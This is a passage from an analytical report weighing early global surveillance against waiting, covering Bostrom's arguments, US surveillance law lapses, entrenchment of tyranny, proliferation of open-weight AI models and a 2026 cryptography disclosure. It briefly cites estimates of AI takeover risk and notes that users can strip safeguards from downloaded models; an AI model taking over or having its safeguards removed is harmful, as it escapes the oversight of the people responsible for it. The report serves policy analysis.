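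Bostrom considers it unsafe to assume that governments would move faster if the danger were greater, since a more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to break an agreement or refuse to join it. He mentions the success of the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals, but countries could comply with that treaty without letting anyone watch their citizens. He also grants that a dominant power could impose a solution faster than states could negotiate one. In that case, he says, a weak form of global governance presumably exists already, so the hard part has been done.

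Slow institutions can also be a reason not to act early, because they are slow to correct their mistakes. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes tend to be hard to change once in place. Their example of a premature rule is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. An unnecessary global surveillance system could do far more harm than an obsolete taping law, so the objection to acting early is stronger for security than for most regulation.

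Bostrom imagines that a biology lab has just published a paper, and that a blogger looking for page views is about to explain how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Intense control could be needed within hours or days of the warning. It could even be needed before the warning, if people deny the danger or if officials cannot explain it without telling attackers what to do.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom gives a reason to expect more time. A dangerous technology may at first be difficult to use and require special equipment, so several years might pass before an average person could master it. During that time, carefully screening the people who work in a few kinds of laboratory could reduce the risk while governments prepare a more lasting solution. Governments had this sort of warning with the early atomic bomb, but they would not have it with a published design that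 works with common materials.

People can also fail to act on the warnings they get. Winter and Bullock argue that institutions are bad at reacting to exponential growth, and cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that solar power would level off or decline while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares AI forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Useful warnings were therefore available, but from people with an obvious interest in making their technology sound powerful.

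**Improvisation would fail.** If building a surveillance system takes years and warning lasts days, starting at the warning is too late. This follows from the other two premises only if nothing quicker can hold off disaster in the meantime. Bostrom describes some emergency measures. States could bar weak suspects from getting the necessary equipment, or require only people on a watch list to wear monitoring devices. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such measures are ugly and would miss anyone who had given no sign of violent intentions, but they could be much quicker than monitoring everyone. Stockpiled masks and air filters might also hold off disaster for a while without any surveillance.

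Bostrom's argument is most convincing for a weapon that appears suddenly, needs only common materials, and can do enormous damage in one use. Waiting for an alarm is then a poor way to learn. Suppose a civilization is certain to learn whether offense or defense dominates, but if offense does, it learns this too late to build surveillance. It ends up with 10 if offense dominates and 100 if defense does, for an average of 55. In the base example, certain learning made waiting worth 80. The difference is entirely due to learning too late that offense dominates. Research that could reveal the danger years in advance would still be worth waiting for.

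Even when the premises hold, they support building surveillance capacity early, but not necessarily using it. Bostrom suggests that a civilization could keep a system on standby, although he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous in itself. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might lower the overall risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project during a crisis. That is possible, but a crisis is also when a government would be most tempted to remove the careful project's safeguards.

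### Building times and AI forecasts

How much a wait matters depends on how long surveillance takes to build and when dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose surveillance takes five years to build, and a civilization waits three years before deciding. If the capabilities arrive in four years, surveillance comes too late even if work starts today. If they arrive in ten years, there is enough time either way. The three-year wait makes a difference only if they arrive between five and eight years from now.

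If surveillance takes time B to build and construction is delayed by W, the delay loses the chance to have it ready when the capabilities arrive between B and B + W from now. Very short forecasts therefore support an immediate start less strongly than they first appear to, because they make waiting dangerous but also make it less likely that a system started now would be ready in time.

Most published estimates of building time are for systems much smaller than global surveillance. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could probably verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in data centers, plus a mutually verified data center that could run computations without revealing private information. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, face severe political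 obstacles. Monitoring data centers is much easier than monitoring everyone on Earth, so a few years is best treated as a minimum for global surveillance. Winter and Bullock also expect governments to need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. They think that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

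Forecasts of AI progress in late 2026 often have shorter timelines than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI models, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Rapid growth compounds over a long building time. If, for illustration, some measure of ability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and about 500-fold in three years.

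AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

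Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied on this assessment more than on any other source when they shortened their forecasts. If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which roughly means AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

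Others expect it to take longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than the short forecasts allow, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Both requirements make sense for a security order, since a civilization that rushed into permanent surveillance because of a 2027 forecast would still have it if the forecast was wrong.

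None of these forecasts gives a date when small groups will be able to cause mass destruction. Highly capable AI could bring that date forward, but it could also speed up vaccines and software repair, or help people learn the balance sooner. It would also make surveillance easier to build, since the High-tech Panopticon depends on software that can interpret what people are doing. AI would probably do less to speed up negotiations between states that distrust each other. If so, rapid progress would shorten the technical work of building surveillance much more than the political work.

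### Current estimates of the risk of delay

Patel (2026) interviewed the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He also worried that a company could lose control of a very powerful system just by holding it back for safety reasons, because he saw a good chance that someone would leak or steal the system or the methods behind it. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

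Waiting can lead to proliferation if a company pauses with poor security, because its rivals may get the technology, after which the company can no longer choose to go slowly. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the security fixes would take months, possibly six to twelve. Unlike global surveillance, they could be finished before many of the dates in the short forecasts.

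Christiano described the risk that AI takes over within the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), he put the risk over three years near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps. Both estimates exceed 8 percent, the catastrophe risk at which waiting became the worse choice in the example with m at 0.5 and q at 0.3.

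This does not mean that a civilization should adopt surveillance immediately. The formula assumes that surveillance removes the whole risk as soon as a civilization chooses it, but a system that takes years to build would leave people exposed to most of the danger in the first year. Surveillance might also be the wrong protection, since watching individuals would not necessarily stop an AI system inside a company's own data center.

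Whether it is better to start surveillance now depends on how much of the risk an early start would remove. If waiting is still worth 65.5 before catastrophe risk and carries a 10 percent risk over the next year, starting now is better only if it cuts that year's risk to below about 2 percent. That seems out of reach for a system that barely exists. Over three years, with a 50 percent risk from waiting, a cut to about 45 percent would be enough. Modest protection could therefore make starting now the better choice over the longer period, provided that people could build it in time and that it worked against the danger in question.

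## How permanent would global surveillance be?

The higher the chance φ that people could later dismantle surveillance, the easier it is to justify building it early. To dismantle a global system, people would have to write off expensive equipment and take away the legal powers of the officials who run it. The hardest obstacle may be the rulers, if they use the system to stay in power. Removing one obstacle does not remove the others. The United States has scrapped surveillance equipment while officials asked to keep the law behind it, and it has let a surveillance law lapse while the collection continued.

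### The argument for entrenchment

Dictatorships fall when foreigners defeat them, when their subjects organize against them, or when their own police and soldiers stop obeying. Global surveillance could make all of these less likely.

A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its critics could not flee to another country. Bostrom calls such a government a single point of failure because, if a harmful ideology took hold, nobody elsewhere could show that a different system works better.

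Opponents inside the system would have trouble even meeting. Encryption would not help them in the High-tech Panopticon, because the authorities could watch what people type and what appears on their screens. Bostrom also suggests that people who believe everything they say is on the record may become guarded and conventional. This would make surveillance harder to reverse even under well-meaning rulers, since a campaign to end it would have to start with a few people saying something unpopular.

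The system Bostrom imagines employs many people in large offices that operate around the clock. They could leak information, go on strike or refuse orders. More capable AI could replace them, and drones could do some of the work of the police. A ruler would then need the cooperation of far fewer people than any past dictator did, but would still depend on whoever maintained the software and on its continuing to carry out his orders.

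A surveillance system set up with good intentions could still be abused later. Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance whom Bostrom quotes, imagines a law that puts cameras in every home but lets officials switch them on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but Sanchez worries that the system "would be difficult to dismantle" and that later officials could turn it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment. Bostrom uses the term turnkey totalitarianism for this situation, in which the equipment for a dictatorship is already in place and only the restraint of those who control it prevents one.

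The argument shows how a regime could last a very long time, but not that it would. Rulers die, and watching the population does not settle who should succeed them. The people with access to the system could also use it against each other. Bostrom thinks a world government might be especially prone to bureaucratic sclerosis, which could make it slow to reform but also bad at repression.

### Scrapping the equipment

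The US National Security Agency (NSA) has voluntarily given up a large surveillance program. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the bulk collection of telephone records, Congress replaced that collection with a narrower program. The new program gathered records of who had called whom, up to two steps away from an approved search term such as a phone number. It still collected nearly a billion records in 2017 and 2018, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*. Klein chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that was reviewing the program when the NSA suspended it in early 2019. By the end of the review, the agency had also decommissioned the equipment.

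The program cost more than $100 million over three years, according to PCLOB. Errors in the data recurred, and the NSA once deleted the records it had collected because it could not separate the proper ones from the improper ones. The benefits were small. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, counts one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. Fifteen intelligence reports used the call records, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have.

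The NSA closed the program despite the money already spent on it. But this was an easy case, because the program was costly, unreliable and nearly useless. A global system that stopped real attacks, or seemed to, would be much harder to give up. Officials can also value a legal power after they have stopped using it. In August 2019, months after the NSA suspended the program, the Director of National Intelligence wrote to senators in support of renewing the expiring provisions.

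Equipment is probably the weakest obstacle to ending global surveillance, since cameras break and software needs constant maintenance. A society that stopped paying for surveillance would lose most of it within years. But it would still know how to rebuild the system, so surveillance could return even after a complete shutdown.

### Ending the legal powers

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a major surveillance power that ended. Investigators could previously use foreign intelligence law to obtain only four types of business records, such as those of storage and car rental companies. As Liu explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021), section 215 let them demand "any tangible thing" and lowered the standard of evidence. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then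 extended it at least six times. The Snowden leaks complicated the next renewal, and the power lapsed on June 1, 2015. Congress restored it a day later with new limits. It lapsed again on March 15, 2020, and a 2025 newsletter, *The Fifth Anniversary of the Death of Patriot Act*, celebrated its end.

This took more than 18 years, and some of the power survived. The expiry clause, quoted in a Department of Justice letter to two senators, returned the law to its wording of October 25, 2001, so investigators kept their older, narrower access to records. Liu adds that they could keep using the expired powers for investigations that had begun, or possible offenses that had taken place, before the deadline. According to PCLOB, the lapse would also end the explicit ban on using the business records provision without a specific search term, which Congress had added to prevent bulk collection.

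By contrast, Congress created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at each renewal. Section 702 allows American agencies to make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. An estimated 349,823 people or groups were targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search for those Americans' messages without a warrant.

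Congress can change a surveillance power when it renews it. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) said that the 2024 renewal of section 702 let the government compel help from a far wider range of American companies. In *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, counts more than 50 reforms in the same law. The FBI's reported searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of about 94 percent, although Goitein warns that the FBI failed to track all its searches. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes section 702 as evidence that repeated deadlines improve deliberation. Congress renewed the power each time, but it at least reconsidered how officials should use it.

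Section 702 lapsed automatically on June 12, 2026. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that members of both parties had helped defeat a temporary extension. The surveillance continued after the repeal because existing court authorizations remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The latest authorization, from March 2026, allows collection until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

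Pressure to restore the law began before it lapsed. On June 6, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. In November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Himes and Senator Mark Warner wanted a renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The law was still lapsed in early December 2026.

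Studies of sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, are mostly pessimistic. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, find that they often fail to limit how long emergency laws last. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, judged from past experience that an upcoming expiry date was unlikely to have much effect on the Australian intelligence service's powers to detain and question people.

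One reason is that legislators may renew powers with little scrutiny. In 2003, the British House of Lords debated whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Only four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. The power ended in 2005, but only after the country's highest court had ruled against it. Parliament replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing those orders.

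Legislators sometimes let a power expire and later restore it. According to the magazine Prospect, Canada's 2001 Anti-terrorism Act set certain investigative powers to expire shortly after the end of 2006. Parliament let them lapse in 2007 and restored them in 2013.

These cases show that renewal is common, that legislators can narrow a power without ending it, and that an expired power may return. They also show how much reformers depended on outside help. Section 215 became politically vulnerable after a leak, and the British detention power ended after independent judges ruled against it. The cases can't tell us how often surveillance powers end, because writers tend to pick controversial examples. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, also noted how few empirical studies of temporary laws existed.

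### Rulers who will not leave

National autocracies give some idea of how long rulers with strong control can last. Communist rule in Russia lasted from 1917 to 1991. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations, since 1948, despite a far richer and freer country next door. Military juntas tend to be short-lived, but regimes built around a ruling party often last for decades. When an autocracy does fall, another often takes its place.

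East Germany is the most useful example because its government relied heavily on surveillance. The Stasi, its secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million people, and a large network of informants. This did not save the government in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. The Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. When around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in October, the security forces let them pass. The ruling party lost its hold on power within about two months, and citizens later occupied Stasi offices to save the files.

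A surveillance state can collapse quickly even when it knows a great deal about its opponents, as East Germany did. But East Germans had a border to cross, and their government depended on a foreign protector that could withdraw its support and on armed men to carry out its orders. A fully automated global surveillance system might have none of these weaknesses.

### A world with no outside

The American evidence has the same problem. Snowden flew to Hong Kong to meet journalists and later found refuge in Russia. In the High-tech Panopticon, his monitoring device could have shown him copying the files, and he would have had nowhere to go. The reforms that followed his leaks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a system that could have prevented the leaks.

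Threats from foreign countries are also one of the main justifications for surveillance. In a November letter asking Congress to restore section 702, the heads of American intelligence and the Attorney General warned of danger to troops abroad as well as to people at home, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A world government could still cite terrorism, but it would face no foreign countries and could not tell its people that they needed surveillance to keep up with a rival.

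Foreigners also get less protection from reform. The warrant requirement that advocacy groups want would protect Americans, although every target of section 702 is a foreigner abroad. Under a global order, everyone would be inside the system. They could form a much larger constituency for reform than any national program has had if they could vote on it, but otherwise nobody would have the protection Americans have now.

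An example constructed for this report shows when it matters most that a global system has nothing outside it. Suppose a global surveillance system starts under accountable control and each year has a 2 percent chance of falling into the hands of rulers who refuse to give it up. In one version, those rulers have a 5 percent chance each year of losing power, after which accountable control returns. In the other, they never lose power. The table gives the chance that the system is under accountable control.

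| Years after adoption | Rulers can lose power | Rulers never lose power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 82% |
| 50 | 72% | 36% |
| 100 | 71% | 13% |

The two versions are almost the same after ten years, because few systems have had time to go wrong, but very different after a century. National experience may therefore be a fair guide to the early years of a global order, when the main question is how often officials escape control, but it is a poor guide to the later years, when the question is whether anyone can remove those who have.

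The assumed 2 percent yearly risk of losing accountable control matters as much as the absence of anyone outside the system. If the yearly risk were 10 percent and unaccountable rulers never lost power, the chance of accountable control after ten years would be only about 35 percent. People would have an unusually strong incentive to seize a system powerful enough to stop every attack, so the risk could well be higher than for an ordinary government.

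### Building in calm or in crisis

Bostrom responds to the fear of tyranny by arguing that starting a surveillance project carefully, before a crisis, could prevent a careless one from being started during a crisis.

Frightened governments can act in haste. The Patriot Act became law about six weeks after September 11, and the British Parliament passed its Coronavirus Act in about four days in 2020. But Congress still limited some of the Patriot Act's new powers with expiry dates.

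Whether the reply succeeds depends on how likely a careless crash program is. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a crisis leads to such a program, and a 60 percent chance that the program would then end in tyranny. Building nothing now then carries an 18 percent risk of tyranny. If a careful system would rule out the crash program, building the careful system is safer as long as its own risk of tyranny is below 18 percent.

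But a crisis could also corrupt the careful system, and officials would already have the equipment. Suppose the system has a 5 percent chance of becoming tyrannical in calm times. If it doesn't, it still faces a 30 percent chance of a crisis, in which officials strip away the safeguards and keep power half the time. The total risk of tyranny is then about 19 percent, slightly worse than building nothing. If the system also prevents half of the crises by stopping the attacks that would cause them, the total risk falls to about 12 percent. The argument therefore depends both on whether a careful system would prevent attacks and on how well its safeguards would hold.

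Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would be willing to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He warns that even well-intentioned expansions of surveillance and policing could radicalize people.

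A novel cannot show how common this is, and Ćirković gives no estimate. But if surveillance drove some people to plan attacks, those plots would threaten safety and could also make the system harder to end, because officials could cite them as proof that it was still necessary.

Bostrom also says that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against mass destruction. This position is stronger than the claim about calm and crisis, because it does not require the careful project to reduce the risk of tyranny. To defend it, one must judge how likely a lasting tyranny and a catastrophe each are, and how bad one would be compared with the other. If rulers can make the system permanent, adopting it early has to be worthwhile even if it can never be reversed.

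### What the evidence suggests about φ

To dismantle surveillance, people have to overcome every obstacle, so φ can be no higher than the chance of overcoming the hardest one. The NSA's decision to scrap its equipment and the lapse of section 215 are encouraging, but both happened in a country where the officials in charge could lose elections and court cases. We can learn almost nothing from them about how to remove rulers who control a global system and do not want to leave.

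This makes a φ close to one hard to believe for any complete global system. A φ of zero is also too pessimistic, at least in the early years, because officials might still answer to courts or voters and some states might still be able to withdraw. For a system that has been complete for a generation or more, nothing in the national record would justify relying on a φ of 0.55, the threshold for early adoption in the example without catastrophe risk. We cannot tell from the evidence whether φ would be above 0.22, the threshold with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe.

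The value of φ also depends on when people learn that defense dominates. They may still be able to dismantle surveillance if they learn this within a few years. But if surveillance delays the discovery by hiding how well ordinary defenses would have worked, the chance of dismantling it may be mostly gone by the time anyone has good reason to try.

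## How permanent is proliferation?

A civilization that waits may later want to reverse the spread of dangerous capabilities, just as one that built global surveillance may want to dismantle it. How much proliferation can be reversed depends on what has spread, and some of it will be permanent.

The chance that surveillance becomes infeasible during the wait, q, is the chance that a capability spreads in that time multiplied by the chance that surveillance is infeasible once it has spread. Surveillance could still catch people who try to use a capability that has spread. It becomes infeasible when so many people could act, with such ordinary equipment, that no system would stop nearly all of them.

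Suppose a weapon design is 90 percent likely to spread, but using it requires a rare material, so surveillance would fail only 20 percent of the time. Then q is 0.18. Now suppose the capability is a program that runs on a laptop. It is just as likely to spread, but surveillance would fail 90 percent of the time, so q is 0.81. Nobody can recall either one once it has spread. With the values in the base example and no risk of catastrophe, waiting is better than surveillance for the weapon design even if the chance of learning the balance is only 10 percent, but worse for the program even if learning is certain.

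### What people can take back

Materials are the easiest to recover. In 1994 the United States, with Kazakhstan's agreement, flew out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had left there. South Africa dismantled all six nuclear weapons it had built. Each kilogram of uranium removed leaves less for anyone else, but pathogens multiply, so one overlooked vial could replace a whole destroyed collection.

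Governments cannot confiscate expertise, but experts retire and can find other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they would not sell their skills abroad. This works best when there are few experts and somebody knows who they are, and it does not stop them from teaching others.

Knowledge is harder to remove because many people and libraries can hold it at once. Even if the details stay secret, others may learn the most useful part, which is that the thing can be done. Digital copies are worse in some ways because they cost almost nothing to make, do not degrade, and can be used by people who do not understand them. But they need a computer to run on.

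### AI models that anyone can download

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can close a user's account, add a safeguard or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, people can run the model on machines the company has no access to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks, explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can then remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

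Open-weight models, which people can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

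The 93-day figure measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now reached, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. When Kimi's weights became public on November 4, the lag was only 64 days, which is how long the public had between the release of a closed model with that score and the release of one that anybody could download and alter. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the interval longer, though outsiders could not have used the extra time without being told.

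The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its later tests of Kimi suggest that the gap has stayed about the same.

The estimated lag of open models also depends on the test, but it stays under a year. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate the lag.

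### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

AI policy researcher Toner thinks the buffer is bound to end because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching last year's best costs much less than it did. A policy aimed at the frontier can focus on a few companies with enormous computing clusters, while a policy meant to keep novices from engineering smallpox has to restrict a particular level of ability, however cheap it becomes.

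She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. In the base example, this would raise q and lower the value of surveillance below 60, so a civilization that waited might find that the option it had preserved was no longer worth much.

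Toner would use the buffer to build defenses, for example by warning the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these examples as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that companies delay open releases by months or years and that researchers get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities are coming. She doubts that this would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

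A simple condition shows why forecasting matters so much. If a protective measure takes time B to install, the buffer lasts L, and people have warning F before the capability first appears, then the measure is ready in time only if

F + L ≥ B.

With a six-month buffer, a measure that takes nine months needs three months of warning. The surveillance system in the earlier example, which took five years to build, would need four and a half years of warning. So if a civilization starts building global surveillance only after it sees a dangerous capability in a leading model, it has probably started too late, at least if the capability is software.

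The buffer also makes q rise suddenly. The earlier calculation of how long to wait used a steady 5 percent chance each year that surveillance would become infeasible. For a capability that already exists in closed models, q may instead stay near zero for six months and then jump when somebody publishes the weights. Suppose surveillance could be ready at once and the yearly chance of learning the balance is 10 percent. Waiting six months raises the expected value from 60 to about 61. If a release then pushes q to 0.9, the value drops by more than five points, to 55.6. The civilization may not know the release date in advance, so it risks this loss by waiting for the one-point gain.

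### A discovery that nobody can withdraw

Events in cryptography in December 2026 show what can happen when a piece of mathematics spreads. On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In a joint statement on the NSA's website (2026), they said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

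Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed," but they do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

A different result had already caused some confusion. On November 30, Anthropic published theoretical attacks on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers found the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The American standards institute, NIST (2026), assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

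Much less is public about the other discoveries. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the vulnerable standards or explained whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

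Withholding a discovery does not stop others from making it. Anyone with a capable enough model could find the same mathematics, and the companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Two of the companies found weaknesses independently, within months, which suggests that others could as well, although the statement does not make clear whether they found the same ones. Secrecy here creates an adaptation buffer of unknown length.

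Defenders may need a long time to prepare. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a June executive order gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. So even companies with inside knowledge and plenty of money expect to need months.

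Some of the exposure will remain after the upgrade. The NSA (2026) separately warned that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware or basic software that may be difficult or impossible to update, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Better encryption cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied, though many secrets lose their value with age.

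Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that a rushed migration will be more expensive than a planned one and could take important systems down. He also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he has no evidence that it did. If it did, an orderly migration could have started much sooner, and defenders lost time they needed.

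The discovery is permanent, but most of the danger can end once people replace the vulnerable encryption. After that, the weakness will matter only for old messages and for equipment that nobody updated. The case is also poor evidence about q, because broken encryption would help a surveillance agency at least as much as the people trying to avoid it.

### Skills, obsolescence and hardware

In their 1995 article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested that even nuclear weapons might be uninvented. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, they argued that design depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. If everyone stopped designing weapons and the experienced designers died without training successors, a later program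 would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

The history of copied bombs gives this some support. Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs by 1945, but did not test their version until 1949. Part of the delay came from obtaining uranium and producing plutonium, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. An American experiment that began in 1964 suggests the opposite. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they had a credible design within about three years. However, they did not have to build it, which would have required much of the practical skill.

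Tacit knowledge is also a weak barrier for anything that comes as a working file, since people can run a model without knowing how to train one. Novices can also get from a model some of the practical advice they used to need a teacher for. Toner quotes OpenAI's evaluation of its Deep Research tool, now long superseded, in which OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Advice is still different from laboratory practice, and how much of the barrier remains is one of the more important things a civilization could learn while it waits.

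Obsolescence may reduce the danger from proliferation more than forgetting does. A downloaded model keeps its abilities forever, but the harm it can do shrinks as people repair the flaws it can find. The AI research newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" with closed ones. Defenders who get the better models first could in principle stay ahead of attackers who rely on older ones. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases.

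Finding a repair is quicker than installing it everywhere. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could exploit browser flaws after developers had published the fixes but before users received them. The delay is worse for pathogens because vaccinating a population takes much longer than updating its browsers.

Computing hardware gives governments something physical to control. Chips are difficult to make, unevenly distributed, and eventually wear out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. By controlling access to chips, a government could restrict who runs the largest models even after their weights leak.

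Hardware control weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Toner accordingly thinks export controls could limit how many actors train frontier models, but are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement. For a fixed dangerous capability, hardware control probably extends the buffer by months or a year, but it does not keep the capability scarce indefinitely.

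### Does openness preserve options?

Some people think that spread protects options, though we have so far counted it only as a loss of them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions, and her government may be able to obtain them through a legal request or a spy. If she runs an open model on her own computer, her questions stay there. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

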